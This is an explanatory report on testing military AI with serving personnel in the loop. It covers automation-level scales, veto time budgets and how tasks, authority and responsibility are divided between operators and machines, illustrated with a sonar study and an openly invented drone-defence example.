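# Testing military AI with warfighters in the loop, and how control is shared between people and machines

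## What does it mean to test military AI with a warfighter in the loop?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out possible targets in images and sonar scans, sift intelligence, plan routes and steer vehicles. A person nearly always reads the output and acts on it or ignores it, or is responsible for stopping the machine when it goes wrong. Testing with a warfighter in the loop means that members of the armed forces who would use the system in operations use it in the test, while testers measure how well the people and the machine do the job together. The engineers and contractors who built the system don't count as warfighters, because they already know where it tends to fail.

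The idea is older than AI. Poor cockpit design limited what American aircrews could do in the Vietnam War, and the US Air Force then spent decades paying closer attention to how crews and aircraft fit together, according to *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), part of a National Academies study of Air Force AI testing. AI adds a new difficulty because nobody writes a model's decision rules by hand, so neither the crew nor the engineers can list in advance the cases the model will get wrong.

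### A sonar aid and its operators

Naval operators scroll through sonar scans of the sea floor, often for hours, looking for objects that could threaten ships. Uncrewed vehicles collect the scans, and software can help by drawing a dashed circle around anything that resembles the type of object the operators are looking for. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) compared how 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in the task performed with and without an aid of this kind.

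When rested, the operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it. They rejected about a fifth of the correct circles and accepted about a quarter of the incorrect ones.

The aid's hit rate is secret. Smith and colleagues disclose only that they matched it to equipment in service and that the aid marked a high proportion of the real targets. Even a commander who knew the figure could not work out from it how many threats the operators would report, because that also depends on which of the aid's circles they believe and what they find for themselves.

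The aid could have had a small benefit or done a small harm, so the near-tie between 79.4% and 78.7% doesn't prove it useless. Each scan held only five main targets, so one extra find moved an operator's score by 20 percentage points. The scoring was also stricter with the aid, because an operator who marked the right object after rejecting the circle around it scored a miss.

Later in the study the same people worked through the night. The aid behaved as before and the hit rate held at about 78%, but the operators' confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and their trust in the aid fell. On a real mission those ratings help to determine what the navy sends out to confirm or destroy the object. A tired operator can therefore pass on worse information with an unchanged hit rate. (Fatigue and practice with the aid grew together over the sessions, and the design can't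 fully pull them apart.)

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, DoD (2024), defines accuracy narrowly, as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications that a model makes over a specific dataset, a definition that does not include the operator.

Testing an aid without its operator can hide harm as well as a missing benefit, because a more accurate aid can raise average performance while making its users less watchful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), civilians did a simpler search task online, looking for a perfect letter T among lopsided ones. A mock aid drew boxes around the letters it "detected". Raising the aid's accuracy from 50% to 95% raised people's overall scores. But when the aid failed to mark a target, its users were less likely to find that target than people who had no aid. Users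 of the most accurate version were also worse at spotting its false alarms than users of the least accurate one.

The person and the machine may also be looking at the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a non-military mathematical model in which the result depends on the AI's capability and the share of its cues that the person already has. When people imperfectly combine the AI's input with their own evidence, the best performer can be the team, the unaided person or the AI alone. The sonar operators and their aid used the same scan, so overlap may partly explain why the aid added so little.

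The National Academies suggest that a human-AI system succeeds when it performs better than the person alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the system. The sonar operators with their aid outperformed operators without it by less than one percentage point. The comparison with the aid alone is classified.

### Two meanings of "in the loop"

People use the phrase in two ways and often slide from one to the other. In the operational sense, it describes a person's part in the machine's decisions, and three short terms recur:

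- In the loop: a person must approve each action.
- On the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: no person takes part once someone has started the system.

Finer scales of autonomy exist, but these three are enough to begin with. In testing, "warfighter in the loop" means that serving personnel used the system while someone measured the result.

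Whether a warfighter takes part in a test is separate from whether a human must approve the system's actions in service. A developer can score a target-recognition model on stored images and report 95% without involving the person who will have to approve every target in service. Testers can also include the crew of a defensive gun that fires by itself, because the crew still decides when to switch it on.

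The two senses depend on each other, though. Suppose a policy requires an operator to approve every strike because the operator will catch the machine's mistakes. The policy sets a procedure, but its justification is a prediction about people, which remains an assumption until operators have faced the machine's mistakes in conditions like those of a real mission. The sonar operators had the authority to reject any circle, and they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones.

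A trial with warfighters shows little unless they do the job they would do in operations. Results from an operator who checks one target at a time don't apply to an operator who watches twenty machines at once. The sonar study used trained personnel and a close copy of the real software, but each simulated scan held ten objects to find, while operators on real missions often get through whole datasets without meeting a threat. People miss rare things more often than common ones, so the study's 79% may overstate how well the same operators would do at sea.

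Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, use a simulation to test how the human's role affects results. A drone scans the road ahead of an uncrewed ground vehicle, a human or an AI judges whether the road is clear of mines, and one or the other picks the route. In one arrangement, the human must approve the AI's classification. In another, the human may veto a route but need not act. In a third, the human and AI each take the terrain they handle best. With technical performance held constant, changing the arrangement significantly changed the results, and some mixed teams' results fell outside the range between the human-only and AI-only results. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with the rest.

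That simulation used formulas to represent the humans. In the approval arrangement, the confidence the simulated human required of the AI fell with each correct call and rose by 20% after the vehicle encountered a mine. Real operators may behave nothing like that, so finding out how they behave requires testing with them.

### The vocabulary of testing

DoD defines an AI-enabled system as any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI. The sonar aid qualifies, as would a robotic vehicle or a program that drafts plans.

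Test and evaluation is the organised gathering of evidence on whether a military system works, is safe and suits its users. Testers collect the data, and evaluators compare actual with expected performance to inform decisions about whether to fix, buy or field the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the American military traditionally divides this work into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check that the system meets its specifications throughout the design period. In operational testing, representative personnel use the system to carry out missions in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A system that fails operational testing goes back to the developmental stage.

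For about 70 years, that sequence worked well for most Air Force weapon systems. The National Academies judge that it fails for AI, partly because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change, so no finished system passes from one stage to the next. Waiting until operational testing to involve serving personnel also makes problems expensive to fix, because the design is mostly settled by the time anyone learns that they misread the system. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, describes testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development as critical to avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies.

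Human systems integration is the practice of designing and testing a system so that its users can work with it effectively and safely. It covers the screen and controls, as well as training and workload. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for setting and assessing measures of human systems integration.

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that pursue the same goal, act on the same situation, and coordinate their actions. The sonar operator and the aid easily meet the first two conditions, but they coordinate little. The aid draws a circle, the operator clicks "accept" or "reject", and nothing the operator does changes where the next circle appears. The National Academies observed that, as of 2023, the Pentagon had concentrated more on AI that augments people in roughly this way than on AI that might serve as a teammate.

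### Four areas of testing

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into areas according to what is being tested. It announced four frameworks in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024), and its slides from earlier that year, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), define each area in one line. The right-hand column below applies these definitions to a sonar aid.

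| Area | What testers evaluate | Example: a sonar aid |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data, on measures that reflect the limits of the system and the mission | How often do the circles fall on real targets? |
| Systems integration | Whether the model is reliable, compatible and secure inside the larger system | Do the circles appear in the right place as the scan scrolls? |
| Human systems integration | Whether the system helps people observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions and carry out missions | Do operators accept the right circles and reject the wrong ones? |
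| Operational | Representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries | Does a tired crew find the mines when an enemy has tried to hide them? |

A system can pass the model and systems integration tests without involving a warfighter. The study by Smith and colleagues belongs under human systems integration. It used real personnel and near-real software, but the participants worked in a soundproof booth and faced no enemy.

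The definition of human systems integration testing follows the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. (This is unrelated to the loop that a person is in or out of.) CDAO uses its steps to sort what users need from a system. For the sonar operator, observing means seeing both the circle and the faint object that has no circle. Orienting means making sense of them, which includes knowing that the aid looks for only one type of target, so a missing circle is no evidence that other types are absent. The operator then decides whether to accept the cue and how confident to be, and acts by reporting the object.

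The division helps testers because each problem needs a different fix. If operators never notice the circle, the designers should change the display. If operators notice it but misunderstand it, a brighter circle won't help, and the problem is probably in the training or in how little explanation the aid provides.

### What the 2024 panel found missing

Nearly all of these definitions are American. In September 2024, a group with members from Britain, Australia, Singapore and the United States discussed the subject at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, an account of the session by Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), argues that many systems rest on the assumption that a human will correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check this effectively. Testers also often fail to account for humans who overrule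 the machine when it is right. The sonar operators made both kinds of mistake, failing to correct machine errors and overruling the machine when it was right.

The panel gave the example of a system whose AI is 95% reliable but whose operators struggle to make up for its failures. In practice, that system may be less reliable than one with a 90% reliable AI and a team that works together better. Helmer and colleagues called measuring this trade-off an open problem.

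An AI model usually needs a huge number of test cases, but for most systems testers might get tens of human participants at best, and each can run only a few cases. Testing also tends to come late in development, when changes are hard to make. Simulated operators would ease both problems, but the panel knew of no validated way to build them. Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, added that testers must repeat their work whenever the setting changes, sometimes quickly and in the theatre of operations.

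More than half of the audience agreed that human-centred testing means testing systems with human operators, in the intended context, before use. Somewhat oddly, more people rejected than accepted the statement that it involves measuring human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing.

The panel had only five specialists and did not survey test programmes, and practice may have improved since. In the United States, at least, the rules have moved towards the panel's position. DoD's manual, issued three months after Seoul, requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks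 of Tearing Down an Old System*.

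## What levels of human and machine autonomy are there?

Levels of autonomy are steps on a scale of how much of a task a machine does without a person. Engineers and armed forces use them to describe how people and machines share control, which can vary even when the software is the same. One operator might pick every target, while another has ten seconds to cancel the machine's pick. Someone has to decide what operators may do about a machine's mistakes before testers can judge how well they cope with them. Many such scales exist, but engineers and armed forces have never agreed on one.

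Older papers use "automation" where newer ones often use "autonomy". Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, try to separate the two. They describe automation as doing a narrow, preprogrammed job, while autonomy has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers didn't plan for. They concede that both run on algorithms, so the distinction is subjective. Most of the scales below don't make it.

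### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could operate remote vehicles and their mechanical arms for search and recovery. Nobody could yet build a fully automatic vehicle for that job, so they laid out the options between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

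An invented example, a small base that expects drone attacks, shows what changes from one step of the scale to the next. The base has a radar, cameras, a jammer and a gun, and one operator controls them over a data link. The numbers given for it later are also invented. The table applies the shortened version of the scale, the one most authors reproduce, to one decision about one approaching drone.

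| Level | What the computer does | What the operator sees and decides | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Watches the raw radar and camera pictures, identifies the drone, chooses a response and fires | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Sees every response, including waiting, and picks one | Everything |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Sees "gun" and "jammer" and picks one | Everything, but may not know what the computer left out |
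| 4 | Suggests one option | Sees "gun" and follows the suggestion or does something else | Everything |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Presses "approve", and the gun fires by itself | The shot, by not approving it |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sees a countdown and decides whether to cancel | The shot, until the countdown ends |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns that the gun has fired | Later shots only, if there is an off switch |
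| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Learns about the shot by asking | Later shots only, after thinking to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sees whatever the computer selects | Later shots only, if the computer reported the first |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sees and decides nothing | Nothing |

The steps differ in kind as well as in size. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the work of finding and sorting options. At level 5 it also carries out the choice, but only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 the gun fires unless the operator stops it. From level 7 upwards the gun behaves the same way, and the levels differ only in how much the computer tells the operator and, at the top level, in whether the operator can intervene.

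The shortened table also left out details of the original. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original table, which ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. At the original level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The popular version changes this to "a restricted time to veto", which doesn't assure the human of enough time. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the list of functions behind the level has no stop function, although the wording clearly requires one.

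The most important detail lost when others reused Sheridan and Verplank's levels was the title, which limited them to "a single elemental decisive step". Other people applied the levels to whole vehicles and whole missions. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

### A separate level for each part of the job

Defending a base takes many steps, and the machine's share of the work can differ from one step to the next. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four types of function, each with its own level of automation. These are gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

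In one version of the base, the radar and cameras search automatically, software labels each object as a drone or a bird, the operator decides what to shoot, and the gun then aims and fires by itself. Automation is high for gathering information, analysing it and acting, but low for deciding. In another version, the operator labels each object by eye from the camera picture, and the gun automatically engages anything labelled hostile, so the analysis is manual and the decision is automatic. Both versions could accurately be called "semi-autonomous", but they fail differently. Testers need to find out whether the operator notices a wrong label in the first version, and how often the operator applies one in the second.

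Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the levels. Designers first ask how a given level would affect people's workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. (Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.) They then consider how reliable the automation is and how bad a wrong action would be. The effects on people come first because automation changes their work as well as reducing it. For example, an operator whose gun aims itself mostly monitors the gun.

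Researchers sometimes combine the four levels into one overall "degree of automation". In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, for instance, a system has a higher degree if the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later stage, such as deciding. This makes experiments easier to compare but hides whether the machine is doing more within a stage or has taken over a later one.

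### Where in, on and out of the loop fit

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit the lowest and highest of the ten levels well but fit the middle ones poorly. At levels 1 to 5, the operator is in the loop, because the gun can't fire without a human decision. At level 6 the operator is on the loop, and at level 10 the operator is out of the loop.

Whether the operator is on the loop or out of it at Level 7 depends on what counts as one action. If the action is a single shot, the operator is out of the loop, because a shot can't be recalled. If it is the defence against a whole raid, the operator is on the loop and can switch the gun off after the first bad shot. This distinction mostly stops mattering for an uncrewed boat that changes course and then reports it, because the boat can turn back.

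In *Designing by Degree*, a Dutch group (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tried to define the terms. They took an eight-level scale from NASA, named each level and specified the human's position relative to the loop. The human "is the loop" at level 1, in the loop at levels 2 to 4, on the loop at levels 5 to 7, and out of the loop at level 8, "mission delegation", where the person sets a goal and hears nothing more.

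Their level 4, "task delegation", shows that the labels are still imprecise. The machine proposes tasks and the human selects one, so the human counts as in the loop. But if the human selects nothing within a preset time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal. Their "human-approved execution" mode can also proceed without a human response, since the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is closer to giving the human a veto than to requiring the human's approval.

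Authors define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, define "in the loop" as complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" as control only over its planning. So "human in the loop" in a specification has little definite meaning until someone writes down what the system does when the human does nothing.

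### The discretion left to the person

Human autonomy is the real discretion a person keeps to choose, refuse, change or stop what the machine does. It can't be calculated by subtracting the machine's level from ten, because "autonomy" covers two different properties of a machine. Johnson and colleagues call them self-sufficiency, which is how well the machine operates without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A gun that can find, track and hit a drone unaided is highly self-sufficient. If it does this only when ordered to, it has no self-directedness, and making it more capable doesn't reduce the discretion of the person who gives the orders.

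Suppose the base runs at level 5, so every shot needs approval. The screen shows a red box labelled "hostile drone", a confidence of 94% and an "approve" button. There is no camera picture and the operator has three seconds. This operator has full formal control and can refuse any shot, but has nothing to base a refusal on except a hunch. (The sonar operators could at least examine the scan under the aid's circle.)

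Now suppose the gun runs at level 7 and selects every shot itself. Before the raid, the operator marks the areas where it may fire, sets a no-fire corridor for friendly aircraft and tells it to engage the fastest drones first. The operator watches the raid and can change any of these settings while it is under way. This operator approves no shots but has far more influence over what the gun hits than the one with the "approve" button.

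The operator can also lose discretion at a stage that looks harmless. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power if one party filters the options and the other cannot know what they were. At level 3, for example, the base's computer might drop "wait and identify" from its list because waiting scores badly. The operator would then be free to choose, but only between two ways of attacking an object that might be a friendly helicopter.

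How closely a person watches a machine is separate from how much the machine can do. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* covers a workshop on uncrewed vessels that set three grades of supervision, called attended, monitored and independent. On an attended vessel, watchstanders supervise continuously and are ready to step in. Operators choose the grade based on the vessel's autonomy, its surroundings and the risk they will tolerate, so the same vessel might need constant watching in a harbour and much less in open water.

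Monitoring an automated system has its own problems. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator in such a job may have full formal authority over the system but be in a poor position to use it when needed.

### A time budget for a veto

A veto is only worth something if there is time to use it. The condition is simple:

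time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the machine fires

Timing starts when the system alerts the operator. Noticing means looking at the alert. Understanding means working out what the object is and whether the machine has identified it correctly. Acting means deciding, pressing the button and getting the command to the gun.

Say a drone approaches the base at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) and the radar detects it 3 km away. The software takes 10 seconds to classify the drone, which flies 500 metres in that time. The gun has to fire by the time the drone is 1 km away, to leave time for a second burst if the first misses. That leaves 1,500 metres, or 30 seconds, for a veto.

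The operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to check the camera and the list of friendly flights, and 2 to cancel, for a total of 18 seconds. The data link adds some delay. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, lists lags of two seconds or more as a known difficulty in flying remote aircraft. If the link adds 2 seconds, the operator needs 20 of the 30 seconds available and can veto in time.

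If the drone flies twice as fast, it covers a full kilometre while the software is classifying it. That leaves 1 km, or 10 seconds, before the gun must fire. This is a third of the time available at the original speed, and the operator still needs 20 seconds. The system's level of autonomy is unchanged and the "cancel" button still works, but the operator can't use it in time.

A larger number of drones has the same effect as higher speed. If five of the slower drones arrive together, the operator notices the alert once and then needs 14 seconds for each drone. Including the link delay, the first decision reaches the gun after 20 seconds and the second after 34, which is too late. A gun that can engage all five will therefore fire at four of them before it receives the operator's decisions on them.

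Operators can respond fast enough on average and still veto too late in some cases. Suppose they have 30 seconds to veto an action and take 20 on average, but need more than 30 in one case out of ten. A tenth of their vetoes then arrive too late. The slow cases are probably the ambiguous ones, which the veto is meant to catch.

The same arithmetic applies when the gun needs approval, but a late approval lets the drone through, while a late veto lets the gun hit whatever it was aiming at. Choosing between levels 5 and 6 therefore means choosing which mistake a slow operator will make. A commander might reasonably prefer the veto against a swarm of attack drones in an otherwise empty sky, but approval looks much better next to a civilian airport.

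Designers can give operators more time for each decision by detecting drones earlier or by asking for fewer decisions. Under the scheme by van Tuijn and colleagues, routine manoeuvres run automatically and the operator focuses on actions that could escalate a conflict. Planners can also lock critical tasks before the mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution during it. The scheme protects the operator's role in principle and frees up some time, but it doesn't change how quickly the drone arrives.

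### Military schemes

The armed forces have mostly tried to avoid fixing one level for a whole system. The US Air Force's chief scientist proposed "flexible autonomy" in 2015, in which control of a task, a subsystem or an entire vehicle passes back and forth between the airman and the machine. (The office is advisory and doesn't set policy.) Its scheme has six common levels:

- Fully manual: the person does everything.
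- Implementation aiding: the person makes all the decisions and the system carries them out, as with a smart weapon that follows human targeting.
- Situation awareness support: the system combines data into a picture that bears on the person's decisions.
- Decision aiding: the system lists options and rates or ranks them.
- Supervisory control: the system runs the whole function while the person sets goals and intervenes as needed.
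- Full autonomy: the system runs the function without human guidance or any ability to intervene.

In most cases the airman decides when to hand control to the system. The office expects airmen to do so more willingly when they trust the system in that situation, can check its performance as it works, face less risk from a mistake, need its speed or reach, and find it easy to understand and work with. At the base, the operator might approve each shot on a quiet night and switch to supervisory control when a swarm appears.

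The machine may take over by itself when the airman is unconscious or cut off, when there is too little time for a person to respond, as with an incoming missile, or when a crash is imminent. An example of full autonomy is an F-16 system that detects an impending collision with the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, steers the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot.

Parts of this scheme are in some tension. The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist wants a manual override available whenever the machine takes over, but its definition of full autonomy excludes one. It also warns designers against adding modes, because people lose track of which mode they are in, yet a system that moves between several levels of autonomy has several modes almost by definition. The office's remedy is a display that keeps both the operator and the machine informed of who is doing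 what. Only a test with real operators can show whether a given display does this in the middle of a raid.

The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, objected that the Pentagon sorted its drones into groups mainly by weight, along with altitude and speed, none of which indicates what a drone can do by itself. Its paper *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022) proposed two linked descriptions instead. The "Warfighter View" follows the way combat pilots divide up their work. It gives separate levels from 1 to 5 for "Core" (flying and navigating), "Mission" (tasks such as managing sensors and releasing weapons) and "Teaming" (working with other aircraft). In the "Engineer View", engineers break the resulting behaviour down into the functions, technology and data they need to build it.

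The five levels are low automation, partial automation, full automation, semi-autonomous and autonomous. The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where most of the decision-making passes from human to machine. Penney and colleagues illustrate it with an uncrewed aircraft that tries to turn in behind an enemy. If the enemy turns towards it and exceeds the programmed limits, a level 3 aircraft flies straight on and gives the enemy an opportunity. A level 4 aircraft starts its turn early or chooses another tactic. Testers can check for this difference by having the target turn and observing how the aircraft responds.

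A level 5 aircraft can also handle events its designers never anticipated, such as a threat it can't identify. Even then, it may alert the human flight lead and propose a course of action for the lead to approve or adjust. The Mitchell Institute's top level therefore leaves room for human approval, while at Sheridan and Verplank's top level the computer ignores the human, so level numbers from different scales aren't equivalent.

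Cowen and Williams, writing for a NATO centre on air power, considered how a system should move between levels over its lifetime. They say a human must be in the loop during testing, training and early fielding. A precautionary phase with the human on the loop may follow, as a step towards systems that run without one. Under this approach, the base would first require a person to approve every shot, then switch to a human veto once the gun had a good record.

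This is sensible, but Cowen and Williams don't say how much evidence would justify each move. A thousand approved shots are also much better evidence about the gun's suggestions than about an operator who now only watches, so each move up needs a new trial with people in it.

They also prefer "management by consent", where the human agrees before the machine acts, to "management by exception", where the human steps in only if something looks wrong, because they think giving consent keeps people engaged. They make an exception for situations with almost no time to respond. Since their subject is hypersonic weapons, that exception could apply to many of the situations they consider.

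### The case against levels

Some critics think defining levels of autonomy is a mistake. The Defense Science Board, an independent panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they did little to help designers. In the Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force's co-chairs called them "counter-productive". They objected that levels draw attention away from the collaboration between computer and operator to the computer itself. They also said levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission.

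The board thought the armed forces were underusing proven autonomous functions such as automatic take-off and landing. It also wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each level of command, and to make the trade-offs visible. A single label on the gun, such as "level 6", can't show these differences. At the base, the division of tasks might differ between the gun's operator and the commander who coordinates several bases, and might change for both once the shooting starts.

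Johnson and colleagues add that a level of autonomy is meaningless until the scope of the task is defined. They cite the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Some could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous at the contest's task. If the task had been to follow an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous. A manufacturer can therefore make almost any machine count as fully autonomous by narrowing the task enough.

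Sheridan reasonably replies in his book that critics fault the scale for failing to guide design, which the original paper never set out to do. Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, returned to the dispute in 2017 in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He makes the modest and probably correct claim that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

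The more practical defence of defining levels is that people who buy, build and test weapons need words for what they want. An order for an "autonomous drone defence system" could produce very different systems. If the order specifies a system that tracks and classifies by itself, needs approval to fire at objects more than 2 km away, and allows a ten-second veto inside that distance, a contractor can price it, a tester can check it, and the buyer can compare bids. Penney and colleagues argue roughly this. They say pilots and engineers misunderstand each other, and a shared set of levels lets pilots describe the behaviour they expect without learning to program.

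The Dutch group tested the idea in a small trial, building two interfaces for supervising uncrewed naval boats. In one, the human selected tasks that the machine proposed. In the other, the machine acted on the human's goals and the human could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was better in every respect. The group then combined the two designs, and two other experts evaluated the result. In the combined design, the machine does most of the observing and interpreting, and the human can call up detailed data. The machine ranks the possible actions and gives its reasons, but the human can create a different one. The machine waits for a human before taking critical actions, but not before routine manoeuvres.

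The group itself describes the scheme for switching between approved and automatic actions as a concept, and four experts' opinions of the design can't show that crews would perform better with it. The scheme is interesting mainly because it comes so close to what the Defense Science Board had asked for, a division of work that varies with the task and the stakes, although the designers built it out of levels. The critics seem to be right that a whole vehicle shouldn't be given a single autonomy level, but they haven't shown that levels are useless for describing one function under stated conditions.

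Even then, one objection from Johnson and colleagues still applies. They want designers to work out what the human and the machine need from each other, and levels of autonomy don't describe this. The gun may need the operator's list of friendly flights, and the operator may need to know why the software called an object hostile. Two bases could have guns with the same levels of autonomy for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and could give their operators the same ten seconds to veto a shot. If only one base displays the software's reasons, its operator may cancel a bad shot while the operator at the other base is still trying to work out why the software called the object hostile.

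## How are tasks, authority and responsibility divided between people and machines?

Function allocation is the explicit assignment of each task to a person, a machine or both. A crew needs to know how autonomous the machine is, who may overrule it, and who will have to explain the result to an inquiry. A badly designed system can make one person answer for a decision that another person or a machine made.

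Designers have a lot of freedom in how they divide tasks and authority between people and machines, as Singh and Szajnfarber illustrate with cars. When a driver drifts out of lane, one car sounds a warning and another steers back by itself. With adaptive cruise control, the driver hands over part of the driving, while an emergency braking system takes control without the driver's permission.

### One engagement, task by task

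At the invented base from the previous section, which has a radar, cameras, a jammer and a gun, the commander has put the gun in veto mode tonight. It fires at anything the software labels hostile unless the operator cancels within ten seconds, but the operator needs about twenty seconds to check an object and cancel. Friendly helicopters also use the area.

Designers start by listing the tasks. Engineers working alone tend to miss some, so it helps to ask the people who do the job. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the American non-profit MITRE, tells designers to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role. For a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager, that means at least nine interviews.

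For each task, the designers then ask who is able to do it. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), ability depends on whether someone can complete the task, with or without help, and whether they are in the right place and free to do it. An operator who is excellent at identifying drones may be unable to identify one while talking to a helicopter pilot on the radio.

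The designers next consider authority. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) uses the term "authorised power" for the range of actions a person or machine may take without referring to a superior. Anything outside that range is forbidden. Finally, the designers ask who answers for the result, meaning who must explain it afterwards and may face punishment.

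| Task | Who is able to do it | Who has authority over it | Who answers for it | Do authority and responsibility match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Software; operator, given time and a camera picture | Software, because its label stands unless the operator cancels | Operator | No |
| Prioritise targets | Software; operator, for two or three objects | Commander, who set the rule "fastest first" | Commander | Yes |
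| Engage | Gun | Software, once the ten seconds run out | Operator, who signs the firing log | No |
| Stop the shot | Operator, given twenty seconds | Operator | Operator | On paper, but the operator has only ten seconds |
| Monitor the software | Operator, for short periods | Nobody, because nobody listed the task | Operator, by default | No |
| Communicate with friendly aircraft | Operator, when not busy with the gun | Operator | Commander | Yes, because the commander delegated it and can take it back |

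The "cancel" button doesn't give the operator real authority over the engagement, because ten seconds is too little time to make an informed choice. The operator signs the log whether or not they press it.

The commander could fix the problem in the "engage" row in either of two ways, without better software. One is to make the gun wait for the operator's approval, which would give the operator real authority but let some drones through. The other is to keep veto mode and take responsibility for every shot fired in it, because the commander chose that mode.

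Fixing the problem in one row can cause problems elsewhere. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) lists eight problems that researchers can measure in simulations or real operations. They include workload, interruptions by the machine, allocations that prevent people from adapting to the situation, and mismatches between responsibility and authority. The paper recommends examining the measures together because they can conflict. For example, requiring the operator to approve every shot removes a mismatch at the base but adds a decision per drone to the operator's workload.

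The table also applies to only one set of conditions. If the data link fails, the operator still has the authority to stop a shot but is no longer able to, so the designers need another table for link failure.

### Leftover tasks and unlisted ones

Designers often automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants, that the remaining tasks are the ones the designer could not think how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. At the base, the operator might have to deal with the damaged radar, the object that matches nothing in the training data and the helicopter whose transponder has failed.

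The tasks that automation leaves to people tend to be hard, and automation also takes away the practice that would prepare them. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching a machine may now be inexperienced. Operators taking over also lack a feel for what has been going on. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator at the base who looks up at a countdown has ten seconds.

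Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if it was installed because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

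An aid that someone has to check may reduce performance. Bainbridge reports a 1980 study in which performance fell with computer help because the operators still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and machines designed so that faults are obvious before they get out of hand. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant, which would be a demanding standard for a gun. Her paper is mostly argument supported by scattered studies. Chemical plants also don't face an enemy trying to confuse them, but an enemy seems more likely to strengthen her case than to weaken it.

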